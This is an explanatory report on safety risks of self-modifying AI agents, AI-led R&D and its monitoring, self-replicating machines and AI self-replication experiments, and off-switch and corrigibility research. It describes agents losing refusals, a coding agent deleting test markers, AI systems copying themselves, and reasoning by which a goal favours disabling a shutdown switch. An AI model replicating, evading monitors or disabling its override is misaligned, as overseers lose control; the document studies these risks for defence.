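The workflow result has a simple explanation. An automatic search for better coding performance settled on a workflow that generates three answers and combines them, and the combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer. For a request to write malware, that meant choosing real communication with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, the attempts are independent, and the last step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

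0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

Shao and colleagues measured 5.6%. Attempts by the same model are not really independent, so the close match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows that refusals can nearly vanish without any change to the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine found a similar workflow, in which the agent makes several attempts and then chooses one, and Zhang and colleagues counted it among the improvements. They reported no sign of malicious behaviour in their agents, but their benchmarks measured coding, not refusals.

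Memory can mislead an agent even when nobody asks for anything harmful. In the medical scenario, an agent had records in which reassuring people had earned good feedback. When a user had been shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues wrote the records for these 40 cases by hand, so the 71.8% measures how agents respond to misleading experience, not how often they accumulate it. In a smaller simulation, a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety dropped sharply.

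Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained two models on self-generated tasks for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined steadily, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, avoided phishing websites before it trained itself but clicked on them afterwards.

In the same study, eight leading models of the time each wrote tools and reused them in 25 security-sensitive situations, and on average 65.5% of the outcomes were unsafe. There was no earlier score to compare, so this result shows a weakness but not a decline. Some tools were faulty from the start, while others became unsafe in a new setting. One agent wrote a program to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer data, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes,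 which can be enough to identify a patient. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models refused to adopt it only 7.28% of the time. Telling the model to assess the project's safety first raised that rate to 69%.

The other mitigations were also modest: a short round of safety training for the weights, a reminder to treat memories as references, not rules, and a safety instruction for the step that combines answers. All helped, but none fully restored an agent's original level of safety.

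*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues relied on short runs, on unsafe memories that the researchers supplied, and on existing tests not designed for agents that change over time. Its own benchmark follows agents with fixed weights over longer periods and tries to establish whether self-evolution caused each failure. The objection about supplied memories is fair for the handwritten ones, but less so for the coding agent, which wrote its own notes.

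*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Agents in a simulated household stored experience only from harmless tasks, and the researchers tested them with harmful requests every 20 steps. These attacks soon became much more successful and stayed that way, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety fell further. Operators therefore can't count on an agent that has become less safe to recover as it gains experience.

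*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines whether a skill that an agent learned and saved on one task is unsafe on a later one. The medical records example shows why this needs a separate test. The agent wrote the tool while working on customer data, and a check on that data might have found nothing wrong.

### AI work on the next model

Developers also use their current models to help build the next ones. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August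 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document released with the model, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and describes the model as "far from substituting" for research staff. AI can do a substantial share of the work without doubling the pace. If it did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, development would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Even if AI doubled the speed of 90% of the work, development would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Both calculations treat shares of work as shares of time, which is only roughly right. This limit on the overall gain is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*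 reports that the company has run into it because people still have to review the code that Claude writes.

Human supervision at this scale depends heavily on other programs. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people received about 50 of these. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people received roughly one in every one to two million through this process. The people who supervise individual tasks see more, but Anthropic's figures don't show how closely they look.

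All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Business Today notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says public evidence on the subject depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research, and whether oversight can keep pace. Anthropic's closest answer to the first question is that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week in July went to safety work.

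Outside evaluators have begun to check such claims, with limits. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release, with ten business days of access and five tasks for testing capabilities. METR did not set out to verify any threshold, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasons for its conclusions.

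A successor that people test before release is easier to assess than an agent that changes in use. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic found the low refusal rate before customers had the model, in a version that was no longer changing. The system card does not attribute these results to Claude's part in the development work.

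### Finding a bad change and undoing it

The experiments support some forecasts better than others. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to expect higher coding scores, because their system selected for them, but they couldn't predict which features the agents would invent. They anticipated cheating and hid the checks, but discovered agent 114's method only after the agent had used it. Shao and colleagues likewise found the fall in refusals by testing the changed agents. Doing the arithmetic for three attempts beforehand could have warned researchers about the workflow.

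Logs helped explain what had happened. They linked the customer service agent's collapse to a single refund, and the record of code changes showed which lines agent 114 had removed.

Going back to an earlier version should also work better than repairing the new one. The coding agent's refusal rate was 99.4% without notes, so deleting the notes should restore that rate, though it would also erase everything useful the agent had learned. The reminder about memories recovered only 28% of the lost refusals, and the safety instruction recovered 24% of those lost in the workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes going back easy, since its archive keeps earlier agents and the search regularly branches from them. Zhang and colleagues list rollback among the archive's purposes, but they never used the evolved agents for real software development, so the experiment did not test rolling back a deployed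 agent. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as refunds paid by a customer service agent.

The operator also has to know which version to restore. With tests every ten rounds, the last version of the customer service agent the operator knows to be safe is from round 50, and restoring it loses up to ten rounds of learning. When safety declines gradually, as it did in the self-trained models, no version marks where things went wrong, so someone has to decide in advance how much decline is too much.

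Some changes would pass a test and cause trouble later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists research on attacks in which a stored memory stays dormant until a particular trigger activates it. An archived version that looked safe could already contain such a memory. The survey also lists work on drift that spreads from one agent to another. If only one agent were restored, it could pick up the same behaviour from the others again.

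## What does self-replication add, and how can copying be limited?

An operator who finds a fault in a single machine can stop it, repair it or restore an earlier version. If the machine has copied itself, stopping the original leaves the copies running, and each may be making more. Control then depends on how many copies there are, whether anyone knows where they are, and whether people can stop them faster than they multiply.

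### How fast a lunar factory would grow

NASA became interested in self-copying machines because they multiply. In 1979, one of its working groups considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the group estimated that ordinary equipment would take 6,000 years, while equipment that first built more of itself would take less than 20.

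Freitas and Zachary (1981) worked out the growth of a 100-ton seed that takes a year to set itself up and then produces its own weight in machinery every year. If each factory builds its own replica, the number doubles annually, and after T years there are

N = 2^(T−1)

factories, or 512 after ten years. Growth is faster if the factories cooperate. A hundred factories that all work on the next one can finish it in a hundredth of a year, so the time to reach N factories is

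T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N.

By this formula, there would be about 12,000 factories after ten years, together producing over a million tons a year. After 18 years, total output would be around 4 billion tons a year, which Freitas and Zachary compare to the output of all human industry at the time.

A planner who expected 512 factories could find 12,000, even though every factory still had the approved design. A forecast of the number of machines therefore has to account for how they share the work as well as how each one is built.

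Exponential growth cannot go on for long. Freitas and Zachary cite a geometrical argument that factories packed side by side soon enclose one another, which slows growth from exponential to quadratic, though transport routes through the site could postpone this. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that real replicators also wear out, or their owners put them to other work. But these natural limits may come far too late to help a controller who wanted only 500 factories.

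### Pulling the plug

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the full report of the NASA summer study, describes two ways to stop replication. The first is a cutoff in the machine's instructions. The machine crosses off one command for each generation, and replication ends when none are left. The second is a signal from Earth, sent over a special channel, that cuts the main power line of one factory, a group or all of them. The team expected shutting off the power to be comparatively easy because a factory has a central power supply, whereas every cell in a living body produces its own energy.

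The team was less confident about machines that weigh between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, because a large population of them might be almost physically impossible to control. One suggestion was to build predator machines that take the others apart. The team argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if they destroyed machines much faster than the machines could replicate.

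That is true only if the predators arrive early. Suppose 1,000 machines double in number every year, and each predator can dismantle 100 a year. Ten predators are enough to shrink the population. If people wait ten years, there are about a million machines, and shrinking the population takes about 10,000 predators. The team preferred to design limits into the machines from the start, for example by having them stop reproducing when crowded.

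The study also discussed what it called the "unpluggability problem". The team gave two reasons to doubt the common and comforting belief that people can always pull the plug. One was that society may come to depend on the machines. They asked whether society could unplug all its computers, or the Social Security Administration. If lunar factories came to supply much of the Earth's industry, people might be too dependent on them to use even a perfect off switch.

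The other reason was that a machine might learn to disable the switch. The team asked what the least sophisticated machine capable of this would be, and concluded that it would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing programs automatically
- rebuilding or re-equipping itself, especially if the switch is in the hardware

A machine without one of these probably could not defeat its switch. The team did not know whether having all four would be enough.

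A useful self-repairing factory would be hard to build without all of these abilities. Repair requires self-inspection and often rebuilding, and a factory that works for years on unfamiliar ground may need the other two. Coding agents, such as the one that deleted the markers used to test it, already inspect and rewrite their own programs. Designers can't assume that a general-purpose system will be unable to find its off switch, so the switch has to work even if the system finds it.

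Leaving the switch out of the machine's description of itself would probably not help. The team considered doing this with protected functions, but noted that a machine can also copy itself by examining its own body. In von Neumann's scheme, the constructor also builds only what the description covers, so the offspring would have no switch. If every copy is to have one, the switch has to be in the description, where a copying error can damage it.

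Such errors matter more in a growing population than in a single machine. The team warned that if one machine concentrated on reproducing and neglected its other tasks, its descendants might soon dominate. Suppose that 999 machines stop at the planned number, but one has lost its cutoff and its line doubles every year. Within ten years that line has 1,024 members and outnumbers the rest. This requires no intent, because machines that escape the limit keep multiplying while the others stop.

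### Von Tiesenhausen's three control systems

Georg von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer who had been on the team, proposed a more detailed scheme for keeping a population of factories in order. Von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, described three control systems:

- The *autonomous* system holds a model of the factory in its normal states. It compares incoming signals with the model and corrects any deviation.
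- The *external* system responds to the surroundings with stored programs. It ignores anything below a set threshold, so that constant small disturbances don't overwhelm the factory. "External" here refers to the environment and not to people outside.
- The *intelligent* system is optional. It learns, reasons and makes decisions in situations that nobody programmed for.

Von Tiesenhausen kept the most capable system away from the most vital functions. The intelligent system would have no access to the autonomous system, could only coordinate and amplify the external system, and would exist only at the top level of organisation. The water tank needed the same kind of separation between the self-improving program and the monitor that checked it.

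A field of identical factories has controls that a single factory lacks. They regulate the rate of growth and the number of factories at any moment, end growth when the field reaches its planned production capacity, and reprogram factories whose instructions contain copying errors. A factory could not reliably correct its own instructions, because if the error were in its stored model, it would compare itself with the wrong model and find nothing to correct.

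Two other features make unwanted copying less likely. The original seed gives its replicas only the programs they need as subordinates and keeps the supervisory ones. When growth ends, each factory could also dismantle its reproductive equipment and use the parts for production. A software fault can't restart replication in a factory that no longer has the machinery for it. But von Tiesenhausen wanted factories to be able to convert part of their plant back to reproduction if more growth were needed, and a factory that can do this on its own loses much of that protection.

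The scheme barely covers human override. Von Tiesenhausen left for later work the questions of how far people would intervene, at what points and in what form. His design could even obstruct intervention, because its nominal top priority is to keep a factory fully functional, and the autonomous system keeps correcting a deviation until it disappears. A factory built this way might treat a power cut ordered from Earth as a fault and restore the power. To prevent that, designers would have to include "switched off by people" among the normal states in the model.

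### When a line of copies dies out

To end a line of self-copying machines, people have to keep the average number of copies per machine low enough, but they don't have to stop every copy.

Suppose each machine makes a random number of copies, m on average, before it breaks down or someone stops it, and the machines don't affect one another. Mathematicians call this a *branching process*. Starting from one machine, the expected number in generation n is m^n. If m is 0.9, the expected number after 50 generations is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so the chance that any machine is left is at most about 0.5%. The line is certain to die out eventually whenever m is 1 or less, unless every machine makes exactly one copy.

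If m is above 1, the line may survive. Let q be the probability that it dies out. A machine that makes k copies has a line that dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability q^k. Averaging over the possible values of k gives an equation for q. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, the equation is

q = e^(−m(1−q)),

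and the answer is its smallest solution between 0 and 1. For m = 1.5, this is q ≈ 0.42, so the line survives with probability 0.58. The risk of dying out is concentrated at the start. With probability 0.22 the first machine makes no copies at all, and the chance that the line has ended by the third generation is already 0.36.

| Average copies per machine (m) | Chance that the line survives indefinitely | Average number of machines ever built, including the first |
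|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | No finite average |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | No finite average |
| 2 | 0.80 | No finite average |

A line of machines that is certain to die out can still grow large before it does. At m = 0.99, a line totals 100 machines on average, and at m = 1, a few lines grow so large that the average is infinite. A controller therefore needs m to be well below 1.

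If people catch a fraction c of new copies before they can reproduce, the average falls to m(1 − c). To bring it down to 1 or less, they must catch at least

c = 1 − 1/m.

For m = 1.5, that is one copy in three; for m = 10, nine in ten; and for m = 1,000, 999 in 1,000. A lunar factory that needs a year to make a replica leaves plenty of time to catch it, but a program that can copy itself in a few minutes might make hundreds of copies before anyone notices.

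The number of copies when people start to intervene also matters. One line with m = 1.5 has a 42% chance of dying out by luck, but the chance that ten such lines all die out is 0.42^10, or about one in 6,000. This calculation assumes that each line dies out or survives independently. In reality, the copies may share a weakness that lets people stop them together, or one may find a way around a block and pass it on to the others, which raises m for the whole population.

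### Recalling every copy

Suppose an operator sends a stop command to 1,000 copies, and it reaches each one with probability 0.999. The chance that it reaches all of them is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

A stop command that reaches each of 1,000 copies with 99.9% reliability misses one copy on average. An operator may be able to tolerate that if the machines only do a fixed job, but if they replicate and their number doubles every day, one missed copy becomes more than 1,000 machines in ten days. To have a 99% chance of reaching all 1,000 copies with one command, the operator needs a reliability of about 99.999% per copy.

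Sending the command again helps if the failures are independent. The chance that both attempts miss a given copy is then one in a million, and the chance of reaching all 1,000 copies rises to 99.9%. But if a copy missed the first command because its receiver is broken, repeating the command won't reach it.

If m is 1.5, each missed copy has only a 58% chance of starting a lasting line, so the probability that the whole population eventually ends is about 56% instead of 37%. If the operator can also keep m below 1 after the recall, for instance by cutting off supplies, the missed copies and their descendants are certain to die out. A recall and a limit on further copying therefore work much better together than alone.

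The operator also has to know how many copies exist, because 1,000 confirmations prove that the recall succeeded only if there were no more than 1,000 copies. Someone must therefore keep a register that no copy can be left out of. Security measures can also block the operator's commands. The NASA team wanted factories to resist corrupt commands, from outsiders and from one another, because otherwise anyone with a transmitter could shut them down. But if a copying error damages the code a factory uses to authenticate its operator, the factory may reject genuine commands.

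### A counter in each machine

A copying limit built into the machine doesn't need an outside signal. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) models such a limit on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres get shorter each time a cell divides, and a normal human cell can divide only about 40 to 60 times, a maximum called the Hayflick limit.

Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* explains how the machine version works. The machine stores its instructions in a row of magnetic memory cells, with blank cells in front of them. The copier always misses the first cell, so each generation has one fewer blank cell until none remain. The designers set the number of generations by choosing how many blank cells to include. Once those are gone, copying cuts into the instructions themselves, so it would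 make sense to begin them with something replication requires.

Suppose the tail has ten cells, and each machine makes two copies and then retires. The successive generations have 2, 4, 8 and finally 1,024 machines, which makes 2,046 copies in all. If a copying error disables the counter in one machine per million, the chance that at least one of the 2,046 counters fails is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2046 ≈ 0.2%.

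A counter like this limits the number of generations, but not how many copies each machine makes. Designers need a separate limit for that.

| Copies per machine | Copies made in ten generations | Chance that at least one counter fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,046 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 88,572 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 1,398,100 | 75% |
| 10 | About 11 billion | Almost 100% |

If one machine's counter fails, its descendants may inherit the broken counter and have no limit on copying. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben plan for a population of about two million machines on the Moon. At one failure per million machines, at least one counter would probably fail.

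Ellery and Eiben therefore want to protect the counter with error-correcting codes, which add redundant data that lets a machine detect and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to store the count three times and use the majority value. If each stored count fails independently once in a million replications, two of the three fail together about three times in a trillion. Across two million machines, the chance of at least one such failure is less than one in 100,000.

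Protecting all of a machine's instructions is harder. Ellery and Eiben say that an error rate of one bit in a billion is routine for space systems and that one in 10^15 is desirable. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a full description of their lunar seed would take 272 billion bits. At the routine rate, each copy would contain about 272 errors. At the desirable rate, about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error. Most errors would not affect the counter, but they could still produce machines that nobody had approved.

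Error correction protects against accidents, but a machine that can rewrite its own memory might lengthen the tail. In biology, where the idea comes from, cancer cells often escape the limit by rebuilding their telomeres. NASA's team pointed out that a self-copying machine has easier access to its own description than an animal has to its DNA, because the machine's intelligence can read and update that description. Ellery and Eiben propose restricting what the machines can do, by using fixed neural networks that can't learn while in use and by letting machines receive messages but not send them to one another. These restrictions would make the machines less adaptable.

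Experience with living things also suggests caution. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes attempts to stop genetically modified crops from spreading their genes to neighbouring fields by making some of their seeds infertile. Early versions had only limited success.

Ellery and Eiben warn that partial control over how machines learn and evolve is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. This is a good reason not to rely on one safeguard, but partial control is not always worse than none. A copy counter that fails in one project out of 500 makes the other 499 safer, provided that nobody removes other safeguards because of it. Ellery and Eiben's own proposal combines several imperfect limits.

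### Instructions and parts from outside

Some machines are designed so that they cannot copy themselves without continuing outside help. In a *broadcast architecture*, the machines store no plans of their own and receive every instruction from a central transmitter. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends chemical messages to the structures that make proteins. If those messages are blocked, protein production stops.

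When copying depends on a broadcast, switching off one transmitter halts all of it. A stop command has to reach all 1,000 copies, because any copy that misses it keeps going. A lost broadcast message causes a needless interruption instead of an escape. The rules of BattleBots, a televised robot combat competition, follow the same principle by requiring power to a robot's weapons and motion to shut off within one second after its remote control stops transmitting.

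The design works only if the machines can't store the instructions and replay them later, and if nobody else can imitate the transmitter. The whole population also depends on a reliable link. NASA's plan for fully autonomous factories would have removed this protection to make them independent of Earth, although Freitas and Zachary also considered having people on Earth supply the information.

Machines can similarly depend on supplied parts. Studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed from local materials. Engineers call the rest *vitamin parts*. They include electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. If a 100-ton factory contains four tons of them, a delivery of 40 tons is enough for only ten replicas. This limit doesn't depend on the factory's software, so it holds even if the factory has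 lost its counter.

Ellery and Eiben propose two such dependencies for the Moon, which they call kill switches. Salt would have to come from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from a central supply at the lunar south pole. Without either supply, the machines couldn't make magnets for their motors, among other things.

Cutting off supplies takes effect slowly if the machines have stockpiles or can recycle parts from broken machines. A system that redesigns itself might find a substitute, so engineers have to recheck the dependency after each modification. The dependency also has to suit the location, and Ellery and Eiben note that the salt switch wouldn't work on Mars. They also note that central supply points become bottlenecks as the population grows. Machines that already exist can keep running after the supply of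 new parts ends, so people still need a way to stop them.

The strictest option is to build every machine in a central facility that people can close. Ellery and Eiben consider this impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. For a small project, though, that loss may be acceptable.

### AI systems that copy themselves

A program can multiply much faster than a factory because the computers it needs already exist. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could copy themselves. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each of 32 language models the same supporting program, which let the model plan and give commands to a computer.

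The researchers defined self-replication as creating "a running, separated copy" with the same functionality on a device the system can access. Both the model and its agent program had to be running on that device and responding to queries, independently of the original. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but gave it no detailed procedure or help. Each system had ten attempts, and the researchers reset the test environment each time.

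Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters.

Ten attempts per system are too few to estimate success rates precisely. A system that succeeds seven times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, and one that fails all ten times could still succeed in up to a quarter of attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some systems could replicate than that the other 21 could not. The newest model tested dates from January 2025, so later models may well do better.

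OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a more reassuring conclusion about their own models, which completed only a few of the component tasks in the companies' tests. Pan and colleagues point out that the models they tested ranked lower than the companies' models on public measures of general ability. The different results may be partly due to the supporting program that Pan and colleagues designed to make the model plan several steps ahead. The tasks also differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

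Pan and colleagues mainly used models whose weights are public, because a system needs its weights to make an independent copy. If an agent relies on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, its copies rely on those servers too, so the developer can shut down the agent and its copies. This arrangement is the software equivalent of a broadcast architecture. It works only while the weights stay on the servers, because the developer can't recall them once someone has published them.

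The other limits also work differently in software. A counter in an agent's own files offers little protection, because the agent may be able to edit it. A counter kept by the company that rents out the computers is much safer. Computing power takes the place of vitamin parts, since a copy can't run without a processor and enough memory. Unlike the lunar factory's salt, though, computing power is available from more than one supplier.

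In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping them running for long periods. The first models AISI tested could do many of the separate tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. It later reported success rates of over 60% on component tasks.

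It's hard to tell from a component score how often a system would complete the whole process. If replication took four independent steps and each had a 60% chance of success, the whole process would succeed 13% of the time. With three tries at each step, that would rise to 77%. But if the system always failed identity checks, it would never succeed, however well it did on the other steps. The Fudan test avoids this problem by requiring the system to complete the whole process, but in an easier setting.

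### Keeping copies running

NASA's Fertility Test required a robot arm's duplicate to build a third arm, but the Fudan success criterion doesn't require a copy to replicate. Pan and colleagues argue that a copy with the same functionality could also replicate. This is plausible for identical software on a similar computer, but less certain if the computer has less memory or the easiest targets are gone.

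A successful trial also doesn't show that a copy could last. Outside a test environment, a copy can keep running only if someone pays for the computer or nobody notices that the copy is using it. The owner may delete the copy, a provider may close the account, and security staff may look for other copies. RepliBench tests some of the skills involved, but people trying to remove the copies would make the task harder.

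Whether copies spread depends on both the success rate of each attempt and the number of attempts a copy can make before someone shuts it down. In the branching calculation, a copy that succeeds in 70% of its attempts and has time for three makes 2.1 copies on average, so the population is likely to grow. If it has time for only one attempt, the average is 0.7 and the line dies out. A weaker system that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts also averages more than one copy if it has time for more than ten attempts.

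Researchers could estimate m more directly by releasing an agent on a closed network with limited computing power, having a security team hunt for copies, and counting how many copies each copy made over several weeks. The result would apply only to that agent, network and security team, but it would show whether copies go on to make more copies under those conditions, which a single successful copy does not show.

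## When would a system leave its override working?

A stop command can fail even when the system receives it, because the system may have rewritten the part that responds to it. If a system modifies or copies itself, engineers therefore need a reason to expect that later versions will leave the override working.

### Five conditions for an override

An override prevents harm only if five conditions hold:

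1. *Awareness*: a person sees that something is wrong.
2. *Authority*: that person has the right to intervene.
3. *Timing*: the command arrives before the harm does.
4. *Obedience*: the system carries out the command and does not work around it.
5. *Safe stop*: the state in which the system stops is a safe state.

If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the override works 77% of the time. Perfect obedience would raise that only to 81%.

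The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. If the AI stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the AI have to keep running for hours or days.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates a similar but shorter set of conditions, which Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023. The system shuts down when the human orders it to (obedience), the human gives the order whenever stopping is better than letting the system act (vigilance), and an immediate shutdown does no harm on average (caution). Together, these conditions guarantee that using the system does not leave people worse off on average. Nayebi proves that obedience alone is not enough,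 because a system can accept human control and still do more harm than good if people use that control badly.

Awareness, authority and timing depend largely on people and their surroundings, but obedience depends on the system's own program. A system that rewrites its program can therefore stop obeying the override even if nobody tampers with the switch.

### Why a goal can favour avoiding shutdown

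Suppose a program scores a point for every water tank it fills, and will fill 100 tanks if it runs for ten days. There is a 20% chance that the operator will switch it off halfway and it will lose 50 tanks, so its expected total is 90. Disabling the switch takes as long as filling one tank, which would bring the total to 99. If the program picks the action with the highest expected score, it disables the switch. This requires only a goal that it can serve better by running longer, not a fear of death or an instinct for survival. Leaving a copy on another computer would work just as well.

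Soares and colleagues hold that this is true of almost any goal. They add that the problem arises only in a system autonomous and generally intelligent enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building new agents without buttons.

A self-improving system might come to ignore its override without being designed to resist and without calculating that resistance would raise its score. Suppose a search tries many versions of a program and keeps the ones that score highest, while operators stop the program now and then. A version with a bug that makes it ignore stop commands gets more work done, so it scores higher and the search keeps it.

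This argument depends on the kind of goal, however. If the program only has to fill ten tanks today, a shutdown tomorrow won't interfere with its goal. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. It would then have no reason to protect itself, and an attempt to shut itself down could warn people that it had acquired a dangerous ability. Such an AI might threaten people to make them switch it off, but Goldstein argues that designers can overcome this problem. Copies raise a further difficulty, because an AI that seeks only its own shutdown has no particular reason to shut down its copies first.

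Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to show mathematically that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. For example, if a system has nine ways to keep running and one way to shut down, a random ranking of these ten options puts shutdown first only one time in ten. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three challenges to this work. First, Turner's result supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, not the stronger claim that an AI would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe. Second, feasible technical measures might remove the threat. Third, developers don't choose goals at random, so a fact about most possible goals reveals little about the goals of a particular system.

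The third challenge is a good one, and it means that we can't use the argument to predict what any given machine will do. But the argument does shift the burden of proof for systems that change themselves. A developer who relies on having chosen a harmless goal has to show that the system will still have that goal after the changes.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that would give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot's score is whatever the human gains, but the robot doesn't know exactly what the human wants. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

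Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a faultless human is worth 0.6, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by deferring than by choosing an alternative, and does strictly better as long as it considers both good and bad outcomes possible. It loses nothing when the human presses the switch, because such a human does so only when the action would have done harm.

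Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e,

which beats acting at once only while e is below 0.4. If the human simply tossed a coin, deferring would be worth 0.1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want that car to offer its passenger a big red off switch.

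The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring beats acting at once exactly when the human's error rate e is below 1 − p, the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
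|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Self-improvement can therefore weaken this reason to defer. A robot becomes more confident as it learns more about what people want, but also if its learning goes wrong. In both cases it will defer only to humans who make fewer mistakes, although nobody has changed its goal or its switch. The reason to defer is stronger when the bad outcome is worse. If that outcome has a value of −10 instead of −1, a robot that is 99% confident should still defer to a human who errs up to about 9% of the time.

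Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues in which a robot that acts on a fallible person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows every order. On this approach, an engineer who wants strict obedience has to accept a less useful robot.

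Soares and colleagues have a deeper objection, which is that uncertainty about the facts doesn't make an AI accept correction when the mistake is in its rule for interpreting them. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and let it find out what that involves. The AI would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

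Whether a successor defers depends on what it believes. A robot that gains by deferring also gains by building a successor that defers, as long as it expects to remain uncertain. An exact copy starts with the same beliefs, so it has the same reason to defer, but a more careless supervisor could weaken that reason. A more confident successor has less reason to defer, even if its goal is the same.

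### When the system has information that the human lacks

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that the best strategy can then include the system bypassing the human, even if the human is perfectly rational.

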